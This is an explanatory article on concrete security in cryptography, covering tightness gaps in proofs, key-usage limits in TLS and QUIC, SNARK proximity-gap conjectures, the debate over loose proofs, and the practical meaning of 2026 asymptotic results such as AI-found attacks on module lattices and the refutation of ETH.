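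Koblitz and Menezes argue informally that the gap in FDH is harmless. Each signature Alice requests gives her a random-looking number and its RSA inverse. She can make such pairs herself by picking r and computing r^e, so a billion signatures shouldn't help her much. This isn't a proof, because the pairs she makes herself don't belong to messages of her choice. Still, no published attack on FDH uses the gap.

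### A gap that matches an attack

A *message authentication code* (MAC) is a short tag that the sender computes from a message and a secret key. The recipient, who has the same key, recomputes the tag to check that nobody has altered the message. Designers usually prove that a MAC is secure for one pair of users with one key, but a popular protocol may have millions of keys in use.

The natural proof for many users again relies on a guess. Bob assigns the one unknown key he is attacking to one of n users, makes up the other n−1 keys himself, and hopes Alice forges a tag for the user he picked. She does so about once in n times, so the proof loses a factor of n.

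This time Alice can exploit the loss. *Another Look at Tightness* (Chatterjee, Menezes and Sarkar, 2011) considers MACs in which the same key and message always give the same tag. If Alice has the tags of n users on the same message, she can check each key she tries against all n tags at once. She can't choose whose key she finds, but she finds one about n times as fast. With 2^20 users (about a million), this takes about 2^60 trials for 80-bit keys and 2^108 for 128-bit keys, which is still out of reach. The paper also reports similar weaknesses in network authentication protocols and attacks on some disk encryption methods.

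These losses add up. HMAC is a widely used MAC built from a hash function, and many protocols also use it to derive new keys, which requires its output to look random. A theorem by Koblitz and Menezes covers that use, but it loses a factor that grows with the number of queries and the length of the messages. With 2^30 queries, messages of up to 2 GB and 2^25 users, Chatterjee, Koblitz and colleagues put the total loss at 80 bits. This reduces the guarantee for HMAC from 128 bits to 48 with the old hash function MD5, and from 160 to 80 with SHA-1. With SHA-256 and full-length keys, 176 bits remain, which is still ample.

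The cryptographer Pietrzak found an attack showing that part of the HMAC loss is also real. In general, no proof can avoid the factor for queries and message length, although some hash functions might allow a better bound.

The multi-user loss looks just like the one in FDH, since Bob guesses one position out of many in both proofs. But each additional user gives Alice another key that a lucky trial might hit, while an additional FDH signature is much like something she could have made herself. The size of the gap doesn't reveal this difference, so one has to consider the attacks.

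Some results show that a certain type of proof can't close the gap. *On the Adaptive Security of MACs and PRFs* (Morgan, Pass and Shi, 2020) considers attackers who can obtain some users' keys, choosing each victim based on what they have learned so far. It shows that in this setting no tight proof can start from standard assumptions and use the attacker only as a program to run, as almost all reductions do. *Key Encapsulation Mechanism with Tight Enhanced Security in the Multi-User Setting* (Han, Liu and Gu) gives an impossibility result for schemes that deliver secret keys to many users. These results leave open whether an attack exists, and the limit may disappear under a different assumption, as Kakvi and Kiltz showed for FDH.

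A designer can also remove the loss by changing the scheme, as Bellare and Rogaway did. Pan and Wagner (2022), in *Lattice-based Signatures with Tight Adaptive Corruptions and More*, built signatures whose guarantee doesn't depend on the number of users or signatures, even if the attacker obtains some of the keys.

### What repetition costs

Bob also needs a lot of computation to turn a weak attack into a reliable tool. The Blum–Blum–Shub generator, which has a security proof based on the difficulty of factoring, is an example. Suppose Alice can tell ten million of its output bits from random ones with an advantage of 1/100. Her advantage might come from any of those bits, so Bob can only count on predicting a single bit with an advantage of about 1/100 divided by ten million, or 10^-9. To factor a number, he needs reliable answers, which he has to get by majority vote over many predictions.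 With an advantage that small, each reliable answer takes around 10^18 predictions.

The published proofs lose considerably more strength than that. When Koblitz and Menezes applied the theorem to ten million bits of output and a 768-bit modulus, it covered only attackers who run for less than one step. Every real attack takes longer, so the theorem rules out none of them at this size.

### Regev's reduction

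Much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on *learning with errors* (LWE), the problem of finding n secret numbers from many linear equations whose right-hand sides contain small random errors. In 2005 Regev proved that anyone who can solve random instances of LWE can, with the help of a quantum computer, solve the hardest instances of a lattice problem. The lattice problem asks for n short vectors pointing in independent directions, each at most a certain factor longer than necessary. This proof is useful because, as with the Ajtai–Dwork cryptosystem, one only has to assume that the worst instances of the lattice problem are hard.

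Sarkar and Singha (2019), in *Verifying Solutions to LWE with Implications for Concrete Security*, counted the steps in the central part of Regev's reduction. It begins with random lattice points spread widely around the origin and draws them closer in 3n rounds, until they are short vectors. Each round needs at least n new points. To get each point, the reduction finds the lattice point nearest to some target, which takes n stages. The size of the errors in the equations it produces is unknown, so at each stage it runs the LWE solver n times for each of about n² possible error sizes. Altogether it runs the solver 3n^6 times, or about 2^62 times for n = 1,024.

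Other parts of the reduction widen the gap. In 2016 Chatterjee, Koblitz and colleagues estimated the whole gap at n = 1,024 as 2^504. Most of it comes from the weakness of the attacker that Bob has to work with. A very fast attack counts as breaking 128-bit security even if its advantage is only 2^-128, so they assumed a solver that works for about one secret in 2^128, and then with an advantage of only about 2^-128. Compensating for the rare secrets adds 128 bits to the gap, and amplifying the advantage adds 256, because the number of repetitions grows with the inverse square of the advantage. The reduction's own loops add the other 120 bits. Sarkar and Singha found that this count had missed the loop over error sizes, which raises the total to 2^524.

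The fastest quantum method then known for finding a shortest lattice vector would take about 2^293 steps at this size. Suppose the lattice problem in the proof is equally hard. The proof turns an attack on LWE that takes T steps into a lattice method that takes 2^504·T steps, which is faster than the known method only if T is below 2^-211, far less than one step. Assuming equal hardness overstates the difficulty, because the problem asks only for approximately short vectors, which are easier to find than the shortest one.

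One part of the reduction was looser than it needed to be. To check a proposed solution, Regev's solver computes a statistic that averages 0 for wrong answers and at least 0.04 for right ones, and it accepts anything above 0.02. That threshold works for every permitted amount of error once n is large enough. But at n = 1,024, the proof only shows that the check fails at most 81% of the time, and it has to succeed in all 3n^6 cases. Sarkar and Singha calculated that n would have to be about 400,000 for a remotely useful guarantee. In practical systems the errors are small and the statistic for right answers is close to 1, so moving the threshold to about 1/2 makes the check reliable even at n = 100. Regev had no reason to improve the threshold because the choice of 0.02 made no difference to the asymptotic theorem.

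Gärtner (2023), in *Concrete Security from Worst-Case to Average-Case Lattice Reductions*, asked how large n has to be for the proof to guarantee anything useful. He made the reduction more efficient, then designed an encryption scheme around it using a realistic estimate of how hard the lattice problem is. For 128 bits of security, he needed n to be about 35,800. A variant that draws its errors from a less rigid distribution reduced this to 29,900. Typical LWE systems use an n of about 1,000 when they aim for 256 bits.

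Running time explains only part of the difference, since Gärtner still needed an n of about 9,400 when he ignored it. The reduction solves the lattice problem only approximately, and the vectors it finds may be so much longer than the shortest possible that they are easy to find even without the reduction. The tightness gap doesn't include this loss, because it measures only lost time and lost probability of success. An earlier proposal got much smaller sizes by treating the approximate and exact problems as equally hard.

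Many practical systems, including Kyber, which NIST selected for standardisation, use versions of LWE with extra algebraic structure to save space. These versions have their own reductions, and for one of them, Sarkar's *Concrete analysis of approximate ideal-SIVP to decision ring-LWE reduction* again reports a gap too large for any meaningful assurance.

The gap may narrow if hardness is measured by the best success probability of any polynomial-time algorithm. An abstract published by the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2024) describes a reduction that uses this measure to tie LWE much more closely to a lattice problem called bounded distance decoding. Because the measure is defined for polynomial time, it doesn't by itself give a figure for n = 1,024.

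None of these calculations yields an attack, and Gärtner says explicitly that his results don't show that current LWE systems are insecure. Designers of these systems choose sizes by estimating how much computation the best known attacks need, without using Regev's theorem. Whether the gap leaves room for a faster attack on LWE is an open question. Regev's proof requires the errors to be larger than a certain threshold, which might have been only a convenience for the proof. But six years later, Arora and Ge found an algorithm that solves LWE much faster than expected when the errors are smaller than that. Chatterjee, Koblitz and colleagues ask whether the gap might be a similar warning, but they know of no algorithm that exploits it.

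## What did cryptographers change, and what do they still dispute?

In the 1990s Bellare, Rogaway and their colleagues began to write security theorems as formulas that designers could solve to choose parameters. A designer first decides how long an attacker can run, how many messages the attacker can see and what probability of a successful attack is tolerable, then looks for a parameter size that keeps the bound below that probability. This practice took about twenty years to reach the main internet protocols, and cryptographers still disagree about how useful a bound is when its proof is loose.

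### Limits on how much one key may encrypt

TLS is the protocol that secures web traffic. Under version 1.2, from 2008, a connection had to change keys only when a counter of 2^64 records ran out. That never happens in practice, so the long connections in the Sweet32 attack could stay on a single key.

The designers of version 1.3, from 2018, instead used a security bound to set a limit for AES in Galois/Counter Mode (GCM), a form of counter mode that also detects tampering. They advise changing keys before 2^24.5 full-size records, or about 24 million records of 16 KB each (390 GB). They estimate the attacker's advantage at that point to be about 2^-57. The birthday term alone is 2^-60 for the 2^34.5 blocks involved.

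QUIC, a newer transport protocol for the web, has a compulsory limit on how many packets can be encrypted under one key, and its designers published the calculation in 2021. They set the tolerable advantage at 2^-57. Their bound for GCM is 2(qℓ)²/2^128 for q packets of ℓ blocks each, so qℓ must not exceed 2^35. The largest packets have 2^12 blocks, which leaves 2^23 packets, or about eight million, per key. To limit forgery, an endpoint must also close the connection after 2^52 packets fail the tampering check under GCM, or 2^36 under ChaCha20-Poly1305, the main alternative.

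These limits were easy to adopt because changing a key takes almost no effort. Making up for a loose proof usually means larger parameters for everyone, and designers have been much less willing to accept that.

### Tighter proofs for TLS 1.3

At the start of a TLS 1.3 connection, the browser and the server agree on a fresh secret. Early proofs for this step give a security bound that weakens by a factor that grows with the square of the number of sessions, because the reduction must guess which two sessions (one on each side) the attacker will target. With a trillion sessions (about 2^40), that factor is about 2^80, which would reduce the 128 bits of security from a standard 256-bit elliptic curve to 48. Diemert and Jager (2021) concluded in *On the Tight Security of TLS 1.3* that the earlier work showed the design to be secure asymptotically but gave no useful guarantee at the sizes used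 in practice.

Diemert and Jager removed the guess, as did Davis and Günther (2021) in *Tighter Proofs for the SIGMA and TLS 1.3 Key Exchange Protocols*. Both reductions put a freshly disguised copy of the hard problem into every session, much as Coron did with the hash values in FDH, so a successful attack on any session helps solve the problem. They rely on a stronger assumption, that the problem stays hard even for someone who can check candidate answers. Davis and Günther calculated that the new bounds improve on the old ones, in some cases by more than 90 bits, and that the standard curves now reach their intended security levels. Diemert and Jager's bound still loses a factor equal to the number of users when servers sign with RSA.

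These proofs made it possible for the first time to derive the safety of browsers from a theorem, but they didn't change the protocol or how safe browsers were.

### Proof systems that relied on a conjecture

An explicit number can also come from a formula that nobody has proved. The current example is the *SNARK*, a short certificate that a computer ran a program correctly. Anyone can check the certificate much faster than they could rerun the program. Blockchain developers use SNARKs to certify large batches of transactions, and Ethereum's developers want to use systems called zkEVMs to certify whole blocks. *Soundness* means that a false statement has almost no chance of getting a valid certificate. Someone who can forge a certificate can create tokens out of nothing or steal funds (Kadianakis, 2025, *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*).

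Many SNARKs use a Reed–Solomon code to stretch the record of a computation into a longer list of numbers, so that cheating in one place shows up in many. The *rate* ρ is the original length divided by the new one. The verifier reads only a few random positions. If the list differs from every valid codeword in more than a fraction δ of its positions, the probability that s readings all miss the problem is at most (1−δ)^s. Designers want δ to be large because the verifier then needs fewer readings, which makes the certificate shorter.

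To save work, the verifier tests one random combination of many lists instead of each list. This is safe only if a bad list stays bad after the mixing. Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues (2025) describe the required property, a *proximity gap*, in *On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes*. Roughly, if enough combinations of two lists are close to the code, then both lists are close to it too. According to *List-Decoding Counterexamples Yield Lower Bounds on Mutual Correlated Agreement Error* (2026), researchers have proved this property up to the Johnson bound, δ = 1−√ρ. Many designers assumed that it holds almost up to *capacity*, 1−ρ, beyond which the test makes no sense.

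With ρ = 1/4 and a target of 100 bits, the choice of δ has the following effect. The calculation ignores every other source of error.

| Largest δ the designer relies on | Bits per reading | Readings needed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 (only one codeword can be close) | 0.68 | 148 | Proved |
| 0.5 (Johnson bound) | 1 | 100 | Proved |
| 0.75 (capacity) | 2 | 50 | Conjectured, now disproved |

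The last row gives a rule of thumb that designers used for years, which calculates the security level as the number of readings times log₂(1/ρ). The documentation for Plonky3, a toolkit for building SNARKs, now warns that this rule depended on assumptions that experts no longer believe hold in every case.

The change came in November 2025, when six papers on the subject appeared within a week and three of them disproved the conjecture (Mohnblatt, 2025, *Proximity Gaps*). Crites and Stewart (2025), in *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures*, refuted three versions of it that widely used proof systems rely on for security and efficiency. Ben-Sasson and colleagues wrote another of the three papers, and four of its five authors had helped propose the original conjecture.

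The refutations cover only part of the range between the Johnson bound and capacity. Krachun, Kazanin and Haböck (2026), in *Failure of proximity gaps close to capacity*, give a simple counterexample at a distance below capacity proportional to 1/log n, where n is the length of the code. Squaring n only halves that distance. Further below capacity, the question is open and probably hard. Crites and Stewart proved that a strong enough positive answer would also settle open questions about decoding Reed–Solomon codes. Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi (2026), in *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement*, survey the remaining problems as background to an Ethereum Foundation prize for proving or disproving the conjectures.

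This left designers with two options. Mohnblatt estimates that falling back to the nearest parameters that nobody has refuted makes certificates at most 2–3% larger. Falling back to parameters with a proof doubles the size of the certificates and the verifier's work, but hardly changes the prover's work.

The Ethereum Foundation, which supports Ethereum's development, asked zkEVM teams for proved security. Kadianakis, writing for the Foundation in December 2025, warned that a system advertised at 100 bits might really have 80. He set targets of 100 proved bits by the end of May 2026, with certificates of at most 600 KiB, and 128 proved bits by the end of that year, with certificates of at most 300 KiB. Teams therefore had to increase security while shrinking their certificates, although moving to proved parameters tends to enlarge them. He expected newer ways of committing to data to make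 this feasible. To keep the figures comparable, teams had to enter their designs in the Foundation's *soundcalc*, a public calculator that gives results under both the heuristic and the proved bounds.

In *zkEVM Security Sprint*, Khovratovich, Zapico and Kadianakis (February 2026) moved the 128-bit deadline forward to early December and asked each team for a written argument that the parts of its system are secure when combined. In *Formally Verifying the OpenVM RISC-V Extension*, Sun (February 2026) announced 100 bits of provable security for the proving service of his company, Axiom, using OpenVM 1.5.0.

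Progress towards 128 bits has been slower. According to the Ethereum Foundation's *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (August 2026), deployed systems aim for 128 bits of security but are guaranteed that much only if the conjectures hold. The post launched an open contest in which people use AI agents to try to raise the proved security of one fixed Reed–Solomon problem to 128 bits. The proof checker Lean verifies each entry.

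### The argument over loose proofs

Since 2004, Koblitz and Menezes have criticised how cryptographers use proofs. In a 2012 talk, Menezes quoted a referee who described reactions to their papers as "ranging from visceral hatred to adulation".

One of their complaints is that designers advertise a theorem and ignore its numbers. Menezes gave an example from identity-based encryption, where a name or an email address can serve as a public key. In 2008 Boyen compared three such schemes and preferred one partly because it had the tightest proof. But all three proofs were very loose, with gaps that grew at least as fast as the number of hash queries, its square and its cube, respectively. With 2^60 queries, even the tightest proof loses 60 bits. An internet standard that Boyen co-wrote for two of the schemes doesn't recommend larger parameters to make up for the gaps.

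Koblitz and Menezes also object to the word "proof". Outsiders take it to mean certainty and assume only specialists could check it, so they stop asking questions. The two would prefer "argument", which invites people to disagree.

Goldreich replied in 2006 with the essay *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, arguing that the first of these papers contained philosophical flaws and misconceptions about theoretical research. Koblitz and Menezes report that he, Katz and Lindell believe that rigorous proof has been turning cryptography from an art into a science, and that anything less is only a heuristic. Katz also called it snobbery to reject cryptographic proofs because they fall short of the standards of pure mathematics.

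The best argument on this side is probably Damgård's, that even a loose reduction rules out attacks that bypass the hard problem. Without a reduction, a designer has only a list of failed attacks, which can't rule out an attack nobody has tried.

Koblitz and Menezes accept much of this. They agree with Katz about snobbery, and they say proofs force designers to be precise and let testers concentrate on the attacks a theorem leaves open. The remaining disagreement is about what users should conclude when a theorem guarantees nothing at the size they use.

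Menezes listed the possible explanations for a loose proof. Someone may find a tighter one, perhaps after a small change to the scheme or from a different assumption. The scheme may also be secure even though no tight proof exists. In what he called the nightmare scenario, the scheme is insecure and nobody has noticed yet. A different assumption helped in the case of TLS 1.3. The message authentication codes that lose strength with each additional user were an example of the nightmare scenario.

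Menezes described a simple repair for those codes, in which the two parties include in every tag a public string unique to their session. An attacker can then no longer test one trial key against everyone's tags at once, so the attack fails. But the proof for the repaired version still loses a factor equal to the number of users. Someone who read only the two theorems would see the same gap in both and couldn't tell the vulnerable scheme from the repaired one. This supports the critics, because nobody learned of the weakness from the original theorem.

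But insisting on tightness can backfire. Koblitz and Menezes describe a case in which Groth obtained a tighter proof for certain signature schemes by assuming that a less familiar problem was hard. He estimated that the best attack on the problem would take 2^t steps, but Coron and colleagues found one that takes 2^(t/2). If t is 100, that attack removes 50 bits of security, more than many loose reductions lose. A loose proof based on a well-studied problem may therefore be preferable, and the size of the tightness gap alone can't determine which proof is better.

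### Attacks that exist but nobody can find

Another objection is that the definition of a concrete guarantee, "no attack that runs for time t succeeds with probability above ε", covers every program that could exist, including programs that nobody knows how to write.

Hash functions are the simplest example. A hash function maps arbitrarily long messages to, say, 256 bits, so some pairs of messages must have the same hash value. Such a pair is called a collision, and for any collision there is a short program that prints it. No hash function can therefore satisfy a definition that requires that no fast program outputs a collision, even if no human will ever find one.

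Bernstein and Lange (2013), in *Non-uniform Cracks in the Concrete*, showed that the problem extends to the numbers cryptographers use every day. The P-256 elliptic curve is supposed to provide 128 bits of security, but an attack exists that takes only about 2^85 steps if the program comes with a suitable table of about 2^85 entries. Building the table would take about 2^170 steps, far more than breaking a key directly. The standard definition leaves out those steps because it counts only what happens after the program starts. Bernstein and Lange found similar attacks on AES with 128-bit keys and on RSA with 3,072-bit keys, and stressed that none of them puts users at risk.

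This flaw in the definition also affects theorems. Suppose a theorem limits an attacker's advantage to twice the best advantage that any program can have against AES, and a designer fills in a figure based on known attacks. The theorem requires the figure for all programs, known or unknown, which may be much larger. The proof can have the same weakness if its reduction includes a step that nobody can carry out. Koblitz and Menezes consider the practical meaning of such proofs highly problematic and discuss HMAC as an example.

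Rogaway had already proposed a remedy for hash functions in *Formalizing Human Ignorance* (2006). Under his approach, the theorem gives an explicit procedure for turning any forger into a collision-finder and states the resources the procedure needs, rather than stating that no collision-finder exists. Anyone who built a working forger could therefore also produce a collision. The claim that nobody knows how to find one is about people, so it is not part of the mathematics. Bernstein and Lange considered further repairs, such as counting the hardware an attack occupies among the resources it uses, which would weigh heavily against attacks that need enormous tables.

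Rogaway's version states how the difficulty of one attack relates quantitatively to that of another, without giving a final figure for either. The reader has to judge how hard the second attack is, but anyone choosing a key length has to make that judgment anyway.

### What explicit numbers do not fix

A bound is useless if its proof is wrong. In 1994 Bellare and Rogaway published OAEP, a way of preparing a message for RSA encryption, with a proof that it resists attackers who can have other ciphertexts decrypted. Shoup noticed a gap in the proof seven years later. Other cryptographers then found a valid proof for OAEP with RSA, but its reduction is much looser because it roughly squares the attacker's probability of success.

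OCB2, a method of encrypting messages and detecting tampering, appeared in 2004, and the standards body ISO adopted it in 2009. Its security theorem had an explicit birthday-type bound, which implied that forgery after a few messages was practically impossible. In 2018 cryptographers discovered that an attacker who obtains a single suitable ciphertext can forge another with probability 1, although the bound on that probability was close to 0.

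Koblitz and Menezes list ten prominent proofs with errors, seven of them from the field's two leading conferences. The list includes the proof for GCM, in which Iwata, Ohashi and Minematsu found a flaw in 2012. They repaired the proof, but with weaker bounds. The list also includes Bellare and Rogaway's 2006 paper on triple encryption, in which they also warned that many proofs "have become essentially unverifiable". Koblitz and Menezes blame the pressure to publish. Proofs often sit in appendices that conference reviewers don't have to read, and the number of papers posted to the field's main archive grew from fewer than four a week in 2002 to 24 a week in 2018.

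The estimated difficulty of the underlying problem can be just as wrong. Koblitz and Menezes list several broken assumptions, including one behind an encryption scheme with a claimed security of at least 80 bits. Attackers recovered its private keys in 5 minutes for one set of parameters and 30 minutes for another. *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the foundation urged users of the privacy app Tornado Cash to withdraw their money because today's computers can attack the cryptography it uses.

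Even a correct proof from a sound assumption covers only the attacks in its definition. In 2001 Krawczyk proved that the way TLS combined CBC encryption with authentication was secure, and assured users that current implementations were safe. His model left out the padding that fills the last block of a message. Two years later, Canvel and colleagues recovered plaintext by observing whether a server rejected a message for bad padding or for a bad authentication tag. The designers of TLS 1.1 made the two cases look almost alike, and in 2011 Paterson and colleagues proved the result secure, as long as attackers can't tell why a message failed. In 2013 AlFardan and Paterson showed that attackers can tell, from tiny differences in timing, and the designers of TLS 1.3 later dropped CBC.

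OpenVM, the proof system with 100 provable bits, had a similar problem in 2026. An AI auditing tool found that one of OpenVM's add-on libraries did not properly check a value from the prover, so programs that used the library would accept false results of a common cryptographic test. Chaliasos and Pham (2026), whose team confirmed the bug, note in *AI meets Cryptography 2* that it lay outside the proof system itself, so the 100-bit figure never covered it. The developers fixed the bug in version 1.6.0.

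## What does an asymptotic attack say about systems of fixed size?

An asymptotic theorem can hide a weakness at the sizes people use, or suggest one that isn't there. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems discovered several algorithms that are faster than all earlier ones on large enough inputs, including some for problems that cryptographers need to be hard. Most of these algorithms appear to be *galactic*, according to *What AI math is like* (2026) by vitalik.eth (Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin). A galactic algorithm has such large hidden constants that it beats its rivals only on inputs far larger than any that people use.

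One of the new algorithms multiplies two n-by-n matrices in O(n^(9/4)) steps, while the standard method takes about n³. For n = 10,000, that is 10^9 steps instead of 10^12, ignoring the constant factor hidden by the O-notation. A constant of 1,000 would cancel the gain at this size. A constant of a million would cancel it for every n up to 10^8, and a matrix of that size has 10^16 entries.

### The attack on module lattices

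On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a set of papers presenting results in lattice cryptography that unreleased Claude models had found. The main result is a quantum algorithm for certain problems of the kind that underlies ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two NIST standards meant to withstand quantum computers. ML-KEM, the standardised version of Kyber, lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures. Ryan, of the security company Trail of Bits, notes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) that most web servers and browsers already support ML-KEM.

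Both standards rely on a compact form of learning with errors (LWE). Ordinary LWE keys are large because every equation needs its own random coefficients. Designers shrink them by grouping the numbers into polynomials with n coefficients each, so that one random polynomial supplies the coefficients for n equations. Cryptographers call the resulting structured lattices *module lattices*. The number n is the *degree*, and the number of polynomials in the secret, k, is the *rank*. In ML-KEM-512, the smallest version of ML-KEM, the secret has two polynomials with 256 coefficients each, or 512 numbers in total.

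The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a newly formed panel of experts, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on the same day. It gives the running time as n^(poly(k) log n), where poly(k) is a polynomial in the rank k, omitting factors polynomial in the input length. If k stays fixed and n grows, the time is n^(O(log n)), which theorists call *quasi-polynomial*. It eventually exceeds every polynomial but grows far more slowly than an exponential.

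The next table shows the factor by which the number of bits of security would grow as n rises from 256 with k fixed, both if the best attack took time exponential in n and if it took time n^(c log n) for some constant c.

| Degree n | Gain in bits, exponential attack | Gain in bits, quasi-polynomial attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1 | 1 |
| 512 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 1,024 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 65,536 | 256 | 4 |

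Strictly speaking, an attack that takes n^(log n) steps doesn't break an asymptotic guarantee, because n^(log n) grows faster than any polynomial. But the designer would have to raise n enormously to make the attack much harder.

### Why the standards fall outside its range

ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and reach higher security levels by raising k, which is not the kind of growth the table describes. In ML-KEM, for example, k, the number of polynomials, is two, three or four. With n fixed, the formula becomes 2^(64·poly(k)), which is exponential in a polynomial in k. Older attacks also take time exponential in k when n is fixed, so the new attack scales no better for these two families.

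In *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, Tsai (2026) quotes a comment in which the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson makes the same point. Aaronson thinks the effect on practical encryption might depend strongly on whether someone can improve the attack's dependence on the rank.

The formula can't give the cost at n = 256. If we ignore poly(k) and every hidden constant, n^(log n) comes to 256^8, or 2^64 operations, which is feasible for an ordinary computation. But CIRG, which used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate its cost, found that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, even against the smallest versions of both standards, ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44, and under assumptions that favour the attacker. The difference comes entirely from the parts that the formula leaves open. Constants hidden in an exponent can have a large effect. For example, multiplying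 the exponent 64 by 16 gives 2^1024.

At this size the attack is much worse than guessing. ML-KEM derives each private key from a 256-bit random seed, so an attacker could find the key by trying at most 2^256 seeds. An MIT cryptographer cited in Inquisitr's *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026) said that the attack would need quantum computers "larger than the Earth".

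FN-DSA, another lattice-based signature scheme that Ryan lists as potentially affected, gets more security by raising the degree n from 512 to 1,024 in its larger version. The new attack scales well as the degree grows, but Ryan notes that all these degrees are much smaller than the extremely large ones the attack requires.

### What people concluded

Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026) reports that Anthropic still considers ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest public-key algorithms available. But the company also said the results lower its long-term confidence in structured lattices, and it called them a limited signal that further weaknesses might be found.

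Ryan explains that the most practical attacks essentially ignore the algebraic structure of a module lattice and treat it like any other lattice of similar size. Security estimates based on these attacks assume that the structure doesn't help an attacker. Confidence has fallen because the structure now does help for quantum computers and very large degrees, and Ryan concludes that cryptographers should reassess the strength of the standard keys.

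Anthropic found no faster quantum attack on unstructured lattices, which make less efficient systems than structured ones but may give attackers less to exploit. It also found no faster attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. CIRG reports that other results in the collection strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices, and it regards all this as meaningful evidence for their security. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard the models searched. CIRG asks AI companies to share what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each.

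Asymptotic attacks on unstructured lattices have also improved. In September, *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gave an algorithm for ordinary LWE that takes about 2^(n/ln ln n) steps, up to a constant in the exponent. It covers two cases. In one, the errors are smaller than any fixed power of n, which puts them below the size that Regev's reduction requires. In the other, the errors can be larger, but the modulus must grow faster than any power of n. The divisor ln ln n is only 1.9 at n = 1,024 and 2.6 at n = 1,000,000, so the trend is far weaker than in the module-lattice attack. Hu says the analysis doesn't directly apply to ML-KEM.

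CIRG recommends that organisations continue moving to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break the systems they use now with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. It advises adopters to pick the highest security level that each application can support. For ML-KEM and ML-DSA this means a larger k, which also increases the resources the new attack needs. It also encourages combining schemes based on different mathematics, designing systems so that a scheme can be replaced quickly, and standardising more alternatives even if they are less efficient.

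NIST (2026) announced on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards. It urged organisations to switch to them faster. NIST was also responding to the NSA, a US intelligence agency, which had urged operators of classified and military networks to switch faster on 2 December. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on the same day the NSA and two other US agencies also announced, as a separate matter, that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography now in use.

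Outside cryptographers mostly urged calm. Ryan advised users of the standards to do nothing for now, since a mistake made while rushing to change keys or algorithms could expose more data than the attack would. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, called the lattice result "completely theoretical" and thought it had received too much attention. If anything, he found it reassuring that AI companies were examining ML-KEM and ML-DSA and that this was the best attack they had found. His argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the companies have published their best attack.

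### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A month before the lattice papers, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which theorists had used since 1999 to argue that various problems are hard. ETH is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any setting of n true-or-false variables meets every condition in a list. Each condition, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", has at most three variables. Trying every setting takes 2^n steps. ETH is the hypothesis that, for some fixed c above 0, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps.

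*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an algorithm that takes 2^(o(n)) steps. For every positive ε, the number of steps is below 2^(εn) once n is large enough, but the notation doesn't specify how large. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that OpenAI's paper gives a rate for its algorithm of 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)) steps, apart from polynomial factors. Both algorithms can also count the solutions, which is harder than deciding whether there are any.

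To see how slowly this improvement arrives, suppose that the hidden constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2:

| Number of variables n | Exponent as a fraction of n |
|---|---|
| 2^10 (1,024) | 1.05 |
| 2^16 (65,536) | 1.00 |
| 2^64 | 0.75 |
| 2^256 | 0.50 |
| 2^1024 | 0.31 |

An exponent of 1.00n is no better than trying every setting, and older randomised algorithms already have an exponent of about 0.39n. On these assumptions, the new algorithm is still slower than they are at 2^256 variables, a number with 78 digits. The true constant may be larger or smaller than 1, so the table doesn't give actual running times. But nobody could write down an instance with 2^256 variables.

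In practice, people solve large 3-SAT instances with programs based on conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). These programs can take exponential time on the worst instances but often do well on those in applications such as checking chip designs. Some researchers have discussed whether a version of the new algorithm could help, but Fortnow writes in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), also on Computational Complexity, that it "will never beat" CDCL.

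The refutation also affects other hard problems less than one might expect. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so every problem in NP reduces to it, but many of these reductions use far more variables than the original problem had. If a reduction turns n items into n² variables, a subexponential 3-SAT algorithm takes 2^(o(n²)) steps, which may be more than the 2^n needed to try every combination. Fortnow therefore finds nothing new for the travelling salesman problem or for Subset Sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. The best algorithms for these still take about 2^n and 2^(n/2) steps, respectively. Subexponential algorithms for all of NP would require a far faster algorithm for 3-SAT, and whether P equals NP remains open.

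Many theorems had the form "if ETH is true, this problem is hard". Their conclusions have lost that support, but as Fortnow notes, the problems may still be hard. Similarly, a cipher may still be secure even if its security proof turns out to guarantee nothing at its key size.

### Attacks built on the refutation

Within a day of the refutations, Rousseau (2026) applied the same method to factoring in *Deterministic Factoring in Time N^o(1)*. The theorem states that a single algorithm factors n-bit numbers in at most C_j·2^(n/j) steps for every whole number j ≥ 1, where C_j is a constant that depends on j. For j = 100 and a 2,048-bit number, the size of many RSA keys, 2^(n/j) is only about 1.5 million, and a laptop could run that many steps in a moment. But the bound multiplies this number by C_100, which the theorem doesn't specify, so it doesn't show whether the algorithm is practical at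 this size. This is an especially clear example of a hidden constant, because choosing a larger j brings the visible factor as close to 1 as one likes.

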